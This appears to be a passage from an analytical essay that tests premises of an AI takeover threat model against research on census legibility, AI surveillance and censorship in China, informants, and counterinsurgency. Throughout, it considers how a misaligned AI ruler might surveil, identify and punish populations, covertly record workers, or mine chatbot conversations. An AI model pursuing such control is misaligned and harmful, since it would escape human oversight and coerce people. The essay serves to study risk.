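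The demographer Robert Myers developed the Myers index in 1940 to measure this kind of guessing. Suppose a village has 100 adults, with ten people whose true age ends in 0, ten whose age ends in 1, and so on up to 9. Thirty of them, three for each digit, don't know their age and give the nearest number ending in 0 or 5. Six of the thirty are right because their true ages end in 0 or 5. The other 24 are wrong, with 12 giving an age ending in 0 and 12 an age ending in 5. The census now shows 22 ages ending in 0, 22 ending in 5, and seven for each of the other eight digits.

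The index adds up how far each digit is from the expected 10% and halves the total, because everyone who wrongly joins one digit is missing from another:

(12 + 12 + 8 × 3) ÷ 2 = 24

The index runs from 0, when all last digits are equally common, to 90, when everyone gives an age with the same last digit. By this measure, at least 24% of the village misstated their age, although 30% did not know their age.

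Because people die, there are normally fewer 79-year-olds than 70-year-olds, so a count of everyone from 20 to 79 finds slightly too many ages ending in low digits even if nobody guesses their age. Myers's method corrects for this by repeating the count ten times, starting at each age from 20 to 29, and adding the results.

Switzerland scored 0.154 in its 2000 census and France 0.315 in 2006. Sierra Leone scored 22.071 in 2004, meaning more than a fifth of its people gave a wrong age. Some of the errors may come from census workers instead of residents. In parts of Nepal in 1961, workers asked a local person for help instead of visiting every home. The source of the errors hardly matters for measuring legibility, since the government gets bad information either way.

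Richer countries generally score better, but Lee and Zhang also compared each country's score with what its income would predict. Pakistan in 1973 did much worse than expected. China in 1982 and Rwanda in 1991 did much better, though both were very poor, so a government can have regular contact with its people without being rich. In Rwanda, officials and militias used local administration and identity cards in the 1994 genocide.

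Lee and Zhang's 2017 article in the *Journal of Politics* extended the measure to some 370 censuses from more than 120 countries between 1960 and 2012, according to Broadstreet's *Count me if you can*, a post on a political science blog. Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*, a set of unsigned study notes on the article, gives the main results. In a sample from 12 countries, including India, Brazil and Italy, more legible provinces collected more income tax. When legibility was one standard deviation higher, tax revenue was higher by between a tenth and a third of a standard deviation, depending on the model. Across countries, more legible populations also had lower infant mortality, higher adult literacy and higher primary school enrolment. For Kenya in the 2000s, according to the notes, one standard deviation more legibility corresponds to about 17 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births and a literacy rate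 11 percentage points higher.

These are correlations, and the literacy result is particularly hard to interpret. People who have been to school are better at working out their age, so schools could improve census data rather than the other way round. The tax result is fairly modest but seems more convincing, because a tax office has an obvious use for a list of names and addresses.

### Two and a half centuries of counting

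A census shows only what a government knew on one occasion. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2020) traces the institutions that gather information in 85 states from 1789 onwards. It combines five of these into an index: regular censuses, registers of births and other life events, population registers, statistical agencies and statistical yearbooks. The index gives a country more credit for achieving something that few countries manage.

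The index also lowers a country's score when its census is out of date. The data come from STANCE, a research programme at Lund University. Its *Information Capacity Dataset Codebook* (2019) assigns 30 points to a census based on a continuously updated population register, 20 to a modern house-to-house census and 10 to a cruder count. Once ten years have passed since its last census, a country loses one point for each further year without a new one.

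Brambor and colleagues point out in a 2016 draft that gathering information also takes reach, because somebody has to visit the places in question. Governments have often relied on others who already had that reach. In 1749 Sweden used the registers that parish clergy already kept to carry out what the draft treats as the first modern census of a populous country. It then kept the results secret, because they showed how few Swedes there were to fight a war. Chile held the first modern census outside Europe and the United States in 1854, after failed attempts in 1831 and 1843, but left out indigenous peoples and the inhabitants of remote areas. A country can therefore score well on the index and still know little about its own frontier.

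States gained information capacity when they extended the vote, but not when political competition increased. This may be because people are more willing to give their details to a government when they get something in return. For example, the United States held its 1790 census to divide seats in Congress among the states. If this explanation is right, the universal basic income in AI 2027 would help an AI find people as well as keep them content, since anyone who wanted the money would have to register.

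### What rulers do with better information

In *Fiscal legibility and state development*, Garfias and Sellars (2024) studied what happened in colonial Mexico when the Spanish Crown suddenly learned more about part of the economy. At first the Crown ruled much of the country through *encomiendas*, grants that let local elites take tribute and labour in return for keeping order and collecting revenue. These elites knew how good a year their district had had, but the Crown did not, so when little money arrived it could not tell bad luck from laziness or theft.

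The model in a 2021 draft by Garfias and Sellars represents this with *q*, the probability that the ruler's information about the year is correct, which ranges from 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) to 1. Suppose the ruler hears that a year was good, receives little tax and wants to dismiss the collector. If *q* is 0.6, four in ten of the years that the ruler believes were good were bad, and even a hard-working collector would have come up short in those. When the ruler would so often dismiss a collector who had worked hard, the threat of dismissal gives the collector little reason to work, so the ruler does better to pay him generously for good results and leave him alone. If *q* is 0.95, only one in twenty of those years was bad, so the ruler can credibly threaten to dismiss a lazy collector and can keep more of the money.

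In the 1550s miners began to refine silver with mercury, using a known amount of mercury for each unit of silver. Mexico produced little mercury, and the Crown made itself the only seller. It could then estimate how much silver a district produced from how much mercury it bought, without relying on people who had a reason to lie.

The share of encomiendas that switched to direct rule, under officials the Crown paid and could dismiss, then rose about 15 percentage points more in mining districts than elsewhere. The extra money from silver does not seem to be the reason, because booms in cochineal, a red dye, made other districts more profitable but no easier to observe, and did not lead to more direct rule. Over the next 200 years the Crown also placed new royal treasuries closer to the mining districts and gave those districts more post offices, since it now had officials to supervise and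 more use for information about what they were doing.

This is good evidence that information can make a ruler less dependent on local middlemen, which is part of premise 3. But mercury was unusually convenient for this purpose because nearly all the silver depended on it and it came from one seller. An AI would need something similar, such as control of payments or electricity, to learn as much with as little effort. The effect was also smaller where the danger of rebellion was greater.

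Replacing middlemen can also make enemies of them. In the eighteenth century, Spain sent out a new type of royal official, the intendant, to tighten its hold on its empire. *Bourbon Reforms and State Capacity in the Spanish Empire* finds that this reform reduced rebellions by exploited indigenous peoples. The reform also increased anti-Spanish feeling among the Creoles, the American-born elite of Spanish descent, and plausibly contributed to the independence movement.

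Recent experiments show that governments need more than information to collect taxes. *Becoming Legible to the State* describes an experiment in Liberia in which researchers used a new property database to put owners' names and photographs of their buildings on tax notices. When the notice also explained the penalties for not paying, the payment rate rose from 2% to almost 10%. About nine in ten owners who received that notice still did not pay, even though it showed them that the government knew who they were.

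Local people may also know things that no database contains. In *Local Elites as State Capacity*, Balan, Bergeron and colleagues compared two ways of collecting property tax in a Congolese city with 45,162 properties. The government assigned some neighbourhoods to its own tax agents and others to city chiefs. Where chiefs collected, the share of owners who paid was 3.2 percentage points higher and revenue was 43% higher, although the chiefs also took more bribes. The small rise in payers increased revenue so much because very few owners were paying in the first place.

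Politics can also limit the value of records. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), a study of the land register that France began under Napoleon, argues that when politics is unstable, better information may raise revenue only at the local level. This suggests that an AI could inherit an excellent register from a collapsing government and still have trouble using it to raise revenue.

### Where armed groups rule instead

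The most direct evidence on premise 2 is an estimate of how many people live in areas that armed groups control or contest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes this estimate each year because its staff have to negotiate with whoever is in charge. ICRC's *204 million people live in areas controlled or contested by armed groups* (2025) estimates that 74 million people live under the full control of armed groups and another 130 million live in areas where such groups are trying to replace the state by force. The total was 30 million higher than in 2021, but slightly below the 210 million that Bamber-Zryd (2024) reported a year earlier in *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2024*.

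These rough figures come from a survey of ICRC delegations. Bamber-Zryd reports that 81% of the armed groups that controlled or contested territory in 2025 had done so for at least four years. More than half of the people affected lived in Africa. In the Americas, 33 million people lived in contested areas but only 2 million lived under an armed group's full control, so governments there more often shared territory with an armed group than lost it altogether. ICRC's *Philippines* (2026) counts about 130 armed conflicts worldwide in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2009.

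Still, 204 million people are only about 2.5% of humanity, and fewer than 1% of people live under an armed group's full control. Most states, including many poor ones, keep armed rivals out of most of the places where people live. Premise 2 is therefore wrong if it means that states usually can't hold their territory, but much stronger if it means that they often can't see or direct the people in it. The ICRC doesn't count failures of that second kind, such as a Liberian landlord ignoring a tax notice or a village where nobody registers births, unless an armed group is also present.

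States also have advantages that an AI might lack. Nearly 200 governments divide the work of governing, and many of them rule people who broadly accept their right to do so. An AI that ruled unwilling people everywhere would face every contested area at once and would probably create new ones. It would need much less information to hold only a few key sites. Armed groups hold territory with very little paperwork. About half collect taxes, but only 4% issue legal documents.

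## Whether AI surveillance would remove the information limit

When the Spanish Crown became the only seller of mercury, it could work out how much silver a district produced without asking anyone who lived there. Phones, bank cards and cameras now give governments similar indirect information about much more of life. A phone records where its owner sleeps, a card records what she buys, and her messages show whom she trusts. These records used to be of limited use in bulk because people had to read them. AI can now read them, and match a face on a street camera to a name in a police file, without an analyst.

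Governments already conduct surveillance at this scale. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) report in *AI-tocracy* that a municipal police department in the Chinese province of Heilongjiang signed a contract in August 2018 for a facial recognition system covering at least 30 million people. In *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism*, the security writer Bruce Schneier describes a similar worry about the United States, where the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency took data from federal agencies in 2025.

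A ruler who wants to know what people are doing has to collect data, interpret it, and cope with people who deliberately hide their activities. If a camera films a man loading fertiliser into a van, for example, the ruler still has to determine whether he is a farmer or a bomb-maker, and a careful bomb-maker will try to look like a farmer. AI makes such footage much easier to use and helps distinguish the two, though less so when bomb-makers are very rare. It helps least when people disguise what they are doing.

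### What it would cost to watch everyone

Bostrom gives the best-known estimate in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He was writing about how a government could protect itself if some discovery made it easy for one person to destroy a city, not about AI takeover. In his imagined "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the system passes the feed to an officer, who can question the wearer through the tag or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers may remove the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own.

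Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world GDP if it cost about $140 per person per year. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been about $1.1 trillion. That was a little over 1% of world GDP at market exchange rates, and under 1% only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. But the difference is small, and $140 is the price at which Bostrom thinks the system would become affordable, not a forecast.

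AI already does most of the watching in this estimate, and humans see only the feeds it flags. The saving from replacing those humans too depends on how often the AI raises an alarm. Suppose there are 8 billion wearers, an officer needs ten minutes to review an alarm, and each officer works 1,800 hours a year and costs $20,000. With one alarm per person per year, the reviews take

8 billion × 10 minutes ≈ 1.33 billion hours,

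which is a year's work for about 740,000 officers. They would cost about $15 billion, or $2 for each person watched. One alarm per person per week would take 52 times as much work. Having humans watch every feed around the clock would take about 4.9 full-time workers per wearer, since a year has 8,760 hours.

| Who watches | Officers needed | Yearly labour cost per person watched |
|---|---|---|
| Humans watch every feed | 39 billion | $97,000 |
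| AI screens, humans review one alarm per person per week | 38.5 million | $96 |
| AI screens, humans review one alarm per person per year | 740,000 | $2 |
| AI screens and reviews | None | None |

The main saving therefore comes from the first step, having AI do the screening. Replacing the reviewers as well matters only if the AI raises a lot of alarms. The $140 would then have to cover the tag, data connection, storage and computing, which is 1.6 cents per hour of footage. If the system looked at one still picture a minute, that would allow a little under 0.03 cents per picture.

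Some governments already spend this much. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, cites a Taiwanese defence institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget. That was about $198.5 billion, or $142 for each of its 1.4 billion people, close to Bostrom's figure. The total covers public security in general, not just surveillance, but it suggests that money would not be the main obstacle for a rich and determined ruler. Even with this spending, China was far short of a Panopticon in 2019.

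Bostrom's government would have public support that a misaligned AI would lack. Almost everyone wants the police to catch people who plan to destroy cities, and Bostrom expects strong support for extreme measures after a few such attacks. He suggests that the system could send suspicious footage to 100 random citizens and forward it to the authorities if at least ten of them thought it worth investigating. If the suspect were plotting against an unpopular AI, the citizens might clear him every time. The AI would also have to get people to wear the tags, including in districts where the government cannot get parents to register a birth. Phones partly solve this problem because people buy and carry them willingly, but people can leave them at home.

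### Facial recognition and protest in China

Beraja and colleagues have done the most careful study of whether this kind of surveillance changes what people do. They used a database of news reports to find 9,267 local protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They then searched nearly three million government purchasing contracts and found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from facial recognition companies.

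Police bought more AI after quarters with more unrest in their prefecture, the level of government below a province. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation measures how widely figures usually spread around their average.

This response makes it hard to tell whether the technology works. The places with the most police AI tend to have the most unrest, so a simple comparison could make AI look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. Some weather makes it easier to gather, and extreme weather can cause hardship that people protest about. A statistical procedure selected the combinations of 18 weather measures, such as thunder, rainfall and visibility, that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the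 same day. Because police can't control the weather, the researchers could test whether the same protest-friendly conditions led to less unrest where police had previously bought more AI.

They did. Measured in standard deviations, the result was roughly

effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI.

In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest was associated with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI, the same weather was associated with an increase of 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had also bought cameras, an equivalent increase in both cut this association by half or slightly more. There was no such reduction with cameras alone, or with AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies. This last result counts against the explanation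 that well-run cities buy more technology and also have fewer protests.

The result for cameras is particularly relevant to premise 3. Chinese police could already film the streets, but filming seems to have discouraged protest only when they also had software to identify the people filmed. This is fairly good evidence that the police had been limited by their ability to interpret footage, and that AI eased this limit.

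The effect is still limited, as three quarters of the weather's effect on unrest remained in a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI. The estimate is also imprecise. It narrowly misses statistical significance in the simplest version of the analysis, but reaches it once the researchers allow for population. Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. According to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, people in China continue to protest about land seizures, unpaid wages, pollution and local corruption. Beraja and colleagues' study also measures unrest rather than what the state knows. Some people may have stayed at home because they expected a camera to recognise them, whether or not it could.

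Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. So the technology seems to have replaced some officers on the street while creating work for others who could use its output.

### Sixteen million informants

In *The Sentinel State*, the political scientist Minxin Pei (2023) argues that Chinese surveillance depends above all on labour. WBUR (2024) reports that he counts about 16 million citizen informants, or roughly one in every 90 people. In an article for the China Leadership Monitor, he writes that surveillance technology has many blind spots and that local officials and informants still do most of the surveillance work. Part of their job is to check on "Key Individuals", for example by confirming that someone who repeatedly petitions the government is at home and not on a train to Beijing.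 The category also includes former soldiers, ethnic minorities and members of groups the government classes as cults.

China has few secret police for its population, however. The Diplomat (2024) compares it with East Germany, whose security ministry, the Stasi, had 91,000 full-time officers, or about 0.6% of the population. The same ratio would give China 8.4 million, but its domestic security agency probably has around 100,000. Even China's uniformed police number only about 2 million, or 0.14% of the population.

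Technology may explain part of the difference, since one officer with a searchable database can do work that once took many officers with paper files. But China also gets ordinary citizens and local officials to do much of the watching, and its police concentrate on a limited number of priority targets. We can't tell from the staffing figures how much each factor contributes. Pei's evidence is strong on how China runs its system but weaker on what AI could do, because a government with millions of informants has little reason to test whether it could manage without them.

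An AI would have more reason to try surveillance, because informants may lie, settle scores or stop reporting. In a 2026 interview with Rory Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, suggests that AI might ease the principal-agent problem by letting a government get information from a machine instead of a person with different incentives.

AI surveillance would remove the information limit only if information reached the centre without passing through officials who could change it. During the pandemic, people in China had a coloured health code on their phones that determined whether they could travel. In 2022, when customers of rural banks in Henan province tried to travel to protest over their frozen savings, local officials reportedly turned their codes red. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) use this case in *The Limits of Authoritarian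 AI* to show how an automated system can become a tool for local officials. They add that officials may hide incidents when Beijing wants calm, or exaggerate threats when it wants vigilance. An AI trained on such reports would learn what officials wanted Beijing to think, so it would need data from phones and sensors that officials could not tamper with.

### Telling a rebel from everyone else

Once the data arrives, a ruler still has to pick out a few dangerous people from a very large number of harmless ones. Anastasopoulos and Lian give a simple example. Suppose that ten people in a population of a million are real threats, and that a surveillance system is right about 99% of people. It will probably catch all ten or miss one, but it will also flag about 1% of everyone else:

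1% × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 innocent people.

Only about one in a thousand of the people the system flags is a threat. Making it less sensitive would spare some innocent people but let more of the ten real threats escape. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this trade-off will never disappear, because no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events.

They are right about a single test, but AI could make second and third tests very cheap. If a second check used different evidence and was also 99% accurate, it would cut the number of innocent people flagged from 10,000 to about 100 while still flagging nearly all the threats. A third such check would cut it to about one. Doctors similarly follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one.

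Repeated checking is reliable only if the checks are wrong about different people. A beekeeper who buys chemicals, drives at night and dislikes phones might look suspicious on every check, while a careful plotter with an ordinary job might pass them all. Repeated checking would therefore clear most innocent people but might never find those who tried hardest to look normal.

In the cases that Law describes, humans still make the final decisions. In Chinese censorship, AI scans posts first and human reviewers rule on the ambiguous ones. The research group InterSecLab found a similar arrangement in leaked documents about surveillance systems that China exports. AI looks for unusual patterns in network traffic and scores users' behaviour, and human analysts review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do. Governments may keep humans in these roles because the technology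 is limited, or just because they want a person to answer for politically sensitive decisions, a reason that an AI ruler would not have.

In Vietnam, the United States used a cruder system, the Hamlet Evaluation System, to rate how secure each settlement was, and the Air Force used the ratings to choose targets. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), Dell and Querubin estimated the bombing's effects using a quirk in how the system reported its results.

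An algorithm combined the answers to 169 questions about a hamlet's security, politics and economy into a score from 1, very insecure, to 5, very secure. The computer then rounded the score to a whole number. Dell and Querubin explain, in a column quoted in Lambert's *More Bombs, More Shells, More Napalm* (2016), that it did not keep the decimals, so Air Force planners never saw them. Planners saw a hamlet that scored 2.49 as a 2 and one that scored 2.51 as a 3. The two were practically the same, but the Air Force was considerably more likely to bomb the first. Comparing hamlets just above and below a rounding cutoff is therefore close to an experiment in which the Air Force chose its targets at random.

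Bombing backfired by increasing the communist insurgents' military and political activity, weakening local government and reducing participation in non-communist civic groups. In a separate comparison across the boundary between two military regions, a strategy of overwhelming firepower plausibly led to more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes towards the United States than the strategy used in the other region.

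A modern computer would have kept the decimals, but that would hardly have helped, because the score described a hamlet as a whole. It didn't identify which residents supported the insurgents or predict how the rest would react to an air raid. Dell and Querubin's results show that a ruler can have a score for every village and still use it in a way that makes more enemies. They tested the effect of bombing, not the accuracy of the scores, so their results don't show that scoring places by computer is useless. As they point out, the results also don't show whether a gentler strategy would have served the United States better than staying out. AI might predict people's reactions better than the Air Force did, but there is no history of people being governed by an AI for it to learn from.

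### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Some of what a ruler needs to know does not exist as data. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). As Acemoglu (2023) summarises it, no central authority can adequately collect and process the scattered information an economy depends on. Galiani, in *AI at Your Side*, gives the example of a pencil. Its wood, graphite, rubber and metal each come through long chains of production that no one person could reconstruct, and thousands of people cooperate to make it with nobody in charge.

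A bigger computer might solve the problem of scattered information, but Hayek also thought that much of this knowledge was constantly changing and tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to state it. A mechanic may know from the sound of a pump that it will fail within a week, even though she has never written this down and might not be able to explain it. Scott's *metis* is much the same kind of knowledge.

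Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could weaken Hayek's argument in two ways. First, it could make tacit knowledge transferable. If a company records the sound of its pumps for a few years, along with the date of every breakdown, a model may learn which sound warns of a failure. Head office could then use that knowledge without the mechanic. Second, AI would let head office process much more of the information it receives. They start from the principle that an organisation should put knowledge and decisions in the same place. This was a reason to let the workshop decide while its knowledge could not leave, but head office could make the decisions if AI lets it have that knowledge.

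Their theory predicts larger companies, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find the early evidence largely fits. They also warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power, but describe choices and conditions that could still favour decentralisation.

This is a good reply to Hayek for a company whose staff cooperate, but an AI governing people against their will would have a harder time. The mechanic could stay quiet about the pump, or report faults that did not exist. Even in an ordinary company, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, centralisation can weaken people's incentive to invest in their own skills. A mechanic whose employer copies everything she learns has less reason to learn anything new. The copied knowledge would then go out of date as the pumps changed, unless the AI had machines of its own that could do the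 work and learn from it. An AI that needs a chip plant to keep running might therefore learn a great deal from recording the plant's work for a few years, as long as the workers didn't realise what the recordings were for.

### People who hide on purpose

People who fear punishment change what they say in public, and AI then learns from those altered statements. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. He finds that AI censors less accurately as repression increases, especially during political crises.

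Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes how Yang tested the idea. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored them with a Chinese social media company's political sensitivity model. Training the model on more posts from censored platforms barely improved it. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users had been freer to write what they thought, made it significantly more accurate.

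This matters most in a crisis because people stop being careful. In a quiet year, few people write that the country's leader should resign, so a model has few examples to learn from. In a crisis, thousands of people write it within an hour, in phrases that are new to the model. Sometimes people protest without writing anything. During the protests against China's Covid restrictions in November 2022, they held up blank sheets of paper, so the censors had no words to ban.

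Foreign data would not fix all of this. Law, a former Hong Kong legislator who is now a democracy activist, notes that mainland slang and wordplay differ from the way people write about politics on Western platforms. He advises Chinese users of those platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that censors learn less about coded language from their posts. An AI that had taken over the whole world would also have no free country left to supply uncensored conversation. It would still have everything people wrote before the takeover, but that writing would become less useful each year.

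Yang's results may not apply fully to newer systems. A large language model trained on a great deal of uncensored text can often work out an unfamiliar pun from its context, without labelled examples of similar posts. Yang has argued that changes to algorithms, computing power or the volume of data are not enough to solve the problem. He is surely right about opinions that people never express, but he may be less right about those they express in coded language.

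AI can also analyze things other than words. Another paper called *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) finds a notable difference between the decisions of automated and human censors in China. The automated system's main strength is building profiles of users and sorting information on a large scale. Someone who never types a forbidden word still has contacts, habits and a daily route. If she leaves her phone at home on the day of a protest, the gap in her record may look suspicious, at least until enough other people do the same.

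A ruler might learn more from chatbots than from any social network. Roberts observes in the interview with Truex that people are turning to a small number of models for answers, which makes control easier. People ask chatbots about debts, illnesses and quarrels that they would never post about. A misaligned AI that ran these services would have some of the candid data that Yang's censors lacked, for as long as people trusted it. That trust could be fragile. Jennifer Pan, who also studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that she once asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall, and that it deleted the whole conversation when Mao Zedong came up. She thinks it is unknown whether AI will make sorting information easier overall, because the same tools produce much more of it.

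Hidden opinion would matter less to an AI that needed only obedience, since it could ignore what people thought as long as they kept working. It might not even have to watch them closely. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people censor themselves far more than the government's actual monitoring could make them, because they believe it sees everything. But this kind of obedience can end suddenly when people discover how many others were also pretending. Farrell gives the example of East Germany, whose rulers were surprised by the scale of public anger in 1989 despite employing the Stasi.

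Hidden actions are a more persistent problem. A technician who wants to damage a power station can leave a valve slightly loose, and it will look like ordinary wear. An AI could compare thousands of valves and detect that too many fail on her shifts. It would have more trouble detecting the sabotage if she did this only once, or if half the staff were doing it.

Hiding also becomes unnecessary when enough people stop caring whether they are seen. After the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI-driven street cameras to identify women who broke its dress code, and many women continued to break it. In January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, not its cameras, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Even perfect facial recognition would only have given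 the government several million names, and it would still have needed people willing to shoot protesters.

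## Why stronger armies fail to hold territory

Iran's government kept power in January 2026 because it had enough armed men who were willing to shoot. Other governments have had plenty of such men and still lost. In 1965 the United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times as many people in its armed forces. Eight years later it withdrew without achieving the secure, non-communist South Vietnam it had fought for.

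In Vietnam, American troops nearly always destroyed North Vietnamese regular units that stood and fought, but they had far more trouble finding the guerrillas. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), calls this the identification problem. Insurgents look like everybody else, and the people around them will not or cannot point them out. The problem is expensive even for rich governments. In 1993 Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5, disclosed that it spent 44% of its budget on the Irish Republican Army, which had around 600 fighters.

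### Control first, cooperation afterwards

In Kalyvas's terms, a government controls an area if its troops and officials can move around safely day and night, and insurgents control one if they can keep the government out day and night. Areas in between are contested, and people there have to satisfy both sides. In the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, a rice farmer might attend an anti-government rally at midnight, watched by a communist organiser, and vote in a government election the next morning, watched by a government official. The communists would then report that 90% of the villagers supported the revolution, and the village chief would report that more than 95% had voted, almost all for anti-communists.

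Kalyvas argues that people in a guerrilla war help whichever side controls the place where they live, because it can protect them if they help and punish them if they don't. This largely reverses the view of many writers on guerrilla war, who assume that people help the side they prefer and that this side then wins. People's help includes information about who is working for the enemy, which lets the side in control use *selective* violence. This punishes particular people for what they have done, and so discourages others from helping the enemy. A side without such information may fall back on *indiscriminate* violence, which punishes people for living in the wrong village or belonging to the wrong group.

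In an imaginary village of 500 people, ten feed and hide guerrillas from a nearby forest, and most neighbours know who the ten are. An army patrol comes through twice a week and leaves before dark, and the guerrillas come at night. The miller wants the guerrillas gone, but if she talked to the patrol, they could kill her before it returned. The army could double its patrols and still learn nothing from her, because she would still be unprotected at night.

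Now suppose that 30 soldiers move into the schoolhouse and stay. After a few months the guerrillas find it too dangerous to visit, and the miller tells the soldiers what she knows. They arrest ten people, eight of whom really were helping. The risk of arrest was therefore

- for a helper: 8 ÷ 10 = 80%
- for anyone else: 2 ÷ 490 ≈ 0.4%

Anyone thinking of helping the guerrillas can see that it is much safer not to. As fewer people help, the soldiers' control grows, and other villagers feel safe enough to talk.

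An army that doesn't want to leave 30 soldiers in every village might instead seize ten of a village's 500 people at random after each ambush. Everyone then runs the same 2% risk whether or not they help the guerrillas, so no one becomes safer by stopping or by never helping at all. If the guerrillas can hide a villager in the forest and get his risk below 2%, he is safer if he joins them. Kalyvas quotes the anthropologist David Stoll, who observed that people may join a revolutionary movement less for its ideals than to save their own lives.

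Armies often use indiscriminate violence even though it can create enemies in this way. In an earlier article, *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas argues that they do so mainly because it takes less time and fewer troops than targeting the guilty. Shelling a village takes an afternoon, while finding out who in it is guilty may take a garrison and several months.

The mechanism may weaken the objection from state failure. The army needs the miller because she knows things it can't learn any other way, and it needs to control the village because she won't talk without protection. If phones, cameras and other sensors could identify the ten helpers, an AI might be able to skip the first two steps and go straight to selective punishment. It would still have to send someone or something to make the arrests, and guerrillas who controlled the village at night could smash the cameras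 or make everyone leave their phones at home. So surveillance would probably help an AI most in places it already partly controlled.

Kalyvas's theory is about where violence happens and why people cooperate, not who wins. He predicts little selective killing where two sides are evenly matched, because nobody dares to inform, and more where one side dominates but lacks complete control. Other researchers have since tested, challenged and refined this model. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2012) reviews their work but sets aside the newer research on whether violence helps to win wars.

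### How often the stronger side loses

Several researchers have counted how often each side wins. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Ivan Arreguín-Toft, 2001) compares wars since 1800 between very unequal sides. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, published two studies of insurgencies: *How Insurgencies End* (Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, 2010) and *Paths to Victory* (Christopher Paul and three RAND colleagues, 2013). *Paths to Victory* compares every insurgency that ended between 1944 and 2010. *Occupational Hazards* (David Edelstein, 2004) examines military occupations, in which a foreign army takes over a country without claiming to own it.

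| Study | Cases | How the researchers judged the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arreguín-Toft | Wars, 1800–1998, with a power gap of at least 5 to 1 | A stalemate or unfinished war counts as a loss for the strong side | Strong side won just over 70% |
| RAND, *How Insurgencies End* | 89 insurgencies | Government win, insurgent win, mixed or ongoing | 28 government wins, 26 insurgent wins, 19 mixed, 16 ongoing |
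| RAND, *Paths to Victory* | 59 finished insurgencies | Whichever side won, or did better in a mixed outcome | 28 government wins, 31 losses |
| Edelstein | 24 occupations since the Napoleonic Wars | Success or failure of the occupation | More failures than successes |

Arreguín-Toft measured power by multiplying a country's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's result, since strong states usually have other commitments. For the United States and North Vietnam in 1965, this gives

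(194 million × 2.5 million ÷ 2) ÷ (19 million × 256,000) ≈ 50,

ten times the gap he required. His way of counting stalemates matters here. If an AI held every city and power station on a continent but could never clear rebels out of the mountains, he would record a defeat for the AI.

He thinks strong sides lose when their approach to fighting doesn't match the weak side's. A *direct* approach attacks the enemy's armed forces, and an *indirect* one attacks the enemy's will to go on. Guerrillas do the latter by wearing an army down, and armies do it by terrorising civilians. When both sides used the same approach, the strong side won 76% of the time. When they used opposite approaches, the weak side won 63% of the time, and wars lasted an average of 4.9 years instead of 2.7. He thinks delay favours the weak side because people in the stronger country expected a quick victory and lose patience.

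Opposite approaches explain fewer defeats than the percentages suggest. The French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces a table, from his later book, of 151 wars in which the two sides used the same approach and only 22 in which they used opposite ones. Its percentages imply that weak sides won about 35 of the same-approach wars and 14 of the opposite-approach wars. So weak sides won most of their victories without the advantage he describes. Some won in open battle, as Ethiopia did against Italy in 1896.

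The RAND studies suggest that outside help matters a great deal. Among insurgencies with a clear winner, those backed by a foreign government won about two for every one they lost, while those whose sponsor had withdrawn completely won one for every four they lost. The median insurgency lasted ten years, and governments did slightly better in longer ones. Insurgents rarely won in middle-income, urbanised countries. Connable and Libicki stress that these are correlations, and that cutting off a sponsor will not necessarily end a particular war.

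In *Paths to Victory*, every winning government reduced the insurgents' supply of recruits, weapons, money, intelligence and safe places, showed that it was committed to winning, and adapted when the insurgents changed their methods. No losing government did all three. Cutting the insurgents' supplies mattered more than reducing their popular support. In 14 cases, the insurgents lost their supplies but kept their popular support, and the government won 12 of those cases. This is some evidence that an unpopular AI could still defeat an insurgency, although insurgents often get their supplies from the people who support them.

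Paul and his colleagues also scored each government by counting how many of 15 good practices it followed and subtracting how many of 11 bad ones it followed. Every government with a positive score won, and every one with a negative score lost. This perfect result is a reason for caution, because the researchers were scoring finished wars whose winners they knew, and some of the good practices, such as making people in government areas feel safe, are hard to separate from winning.

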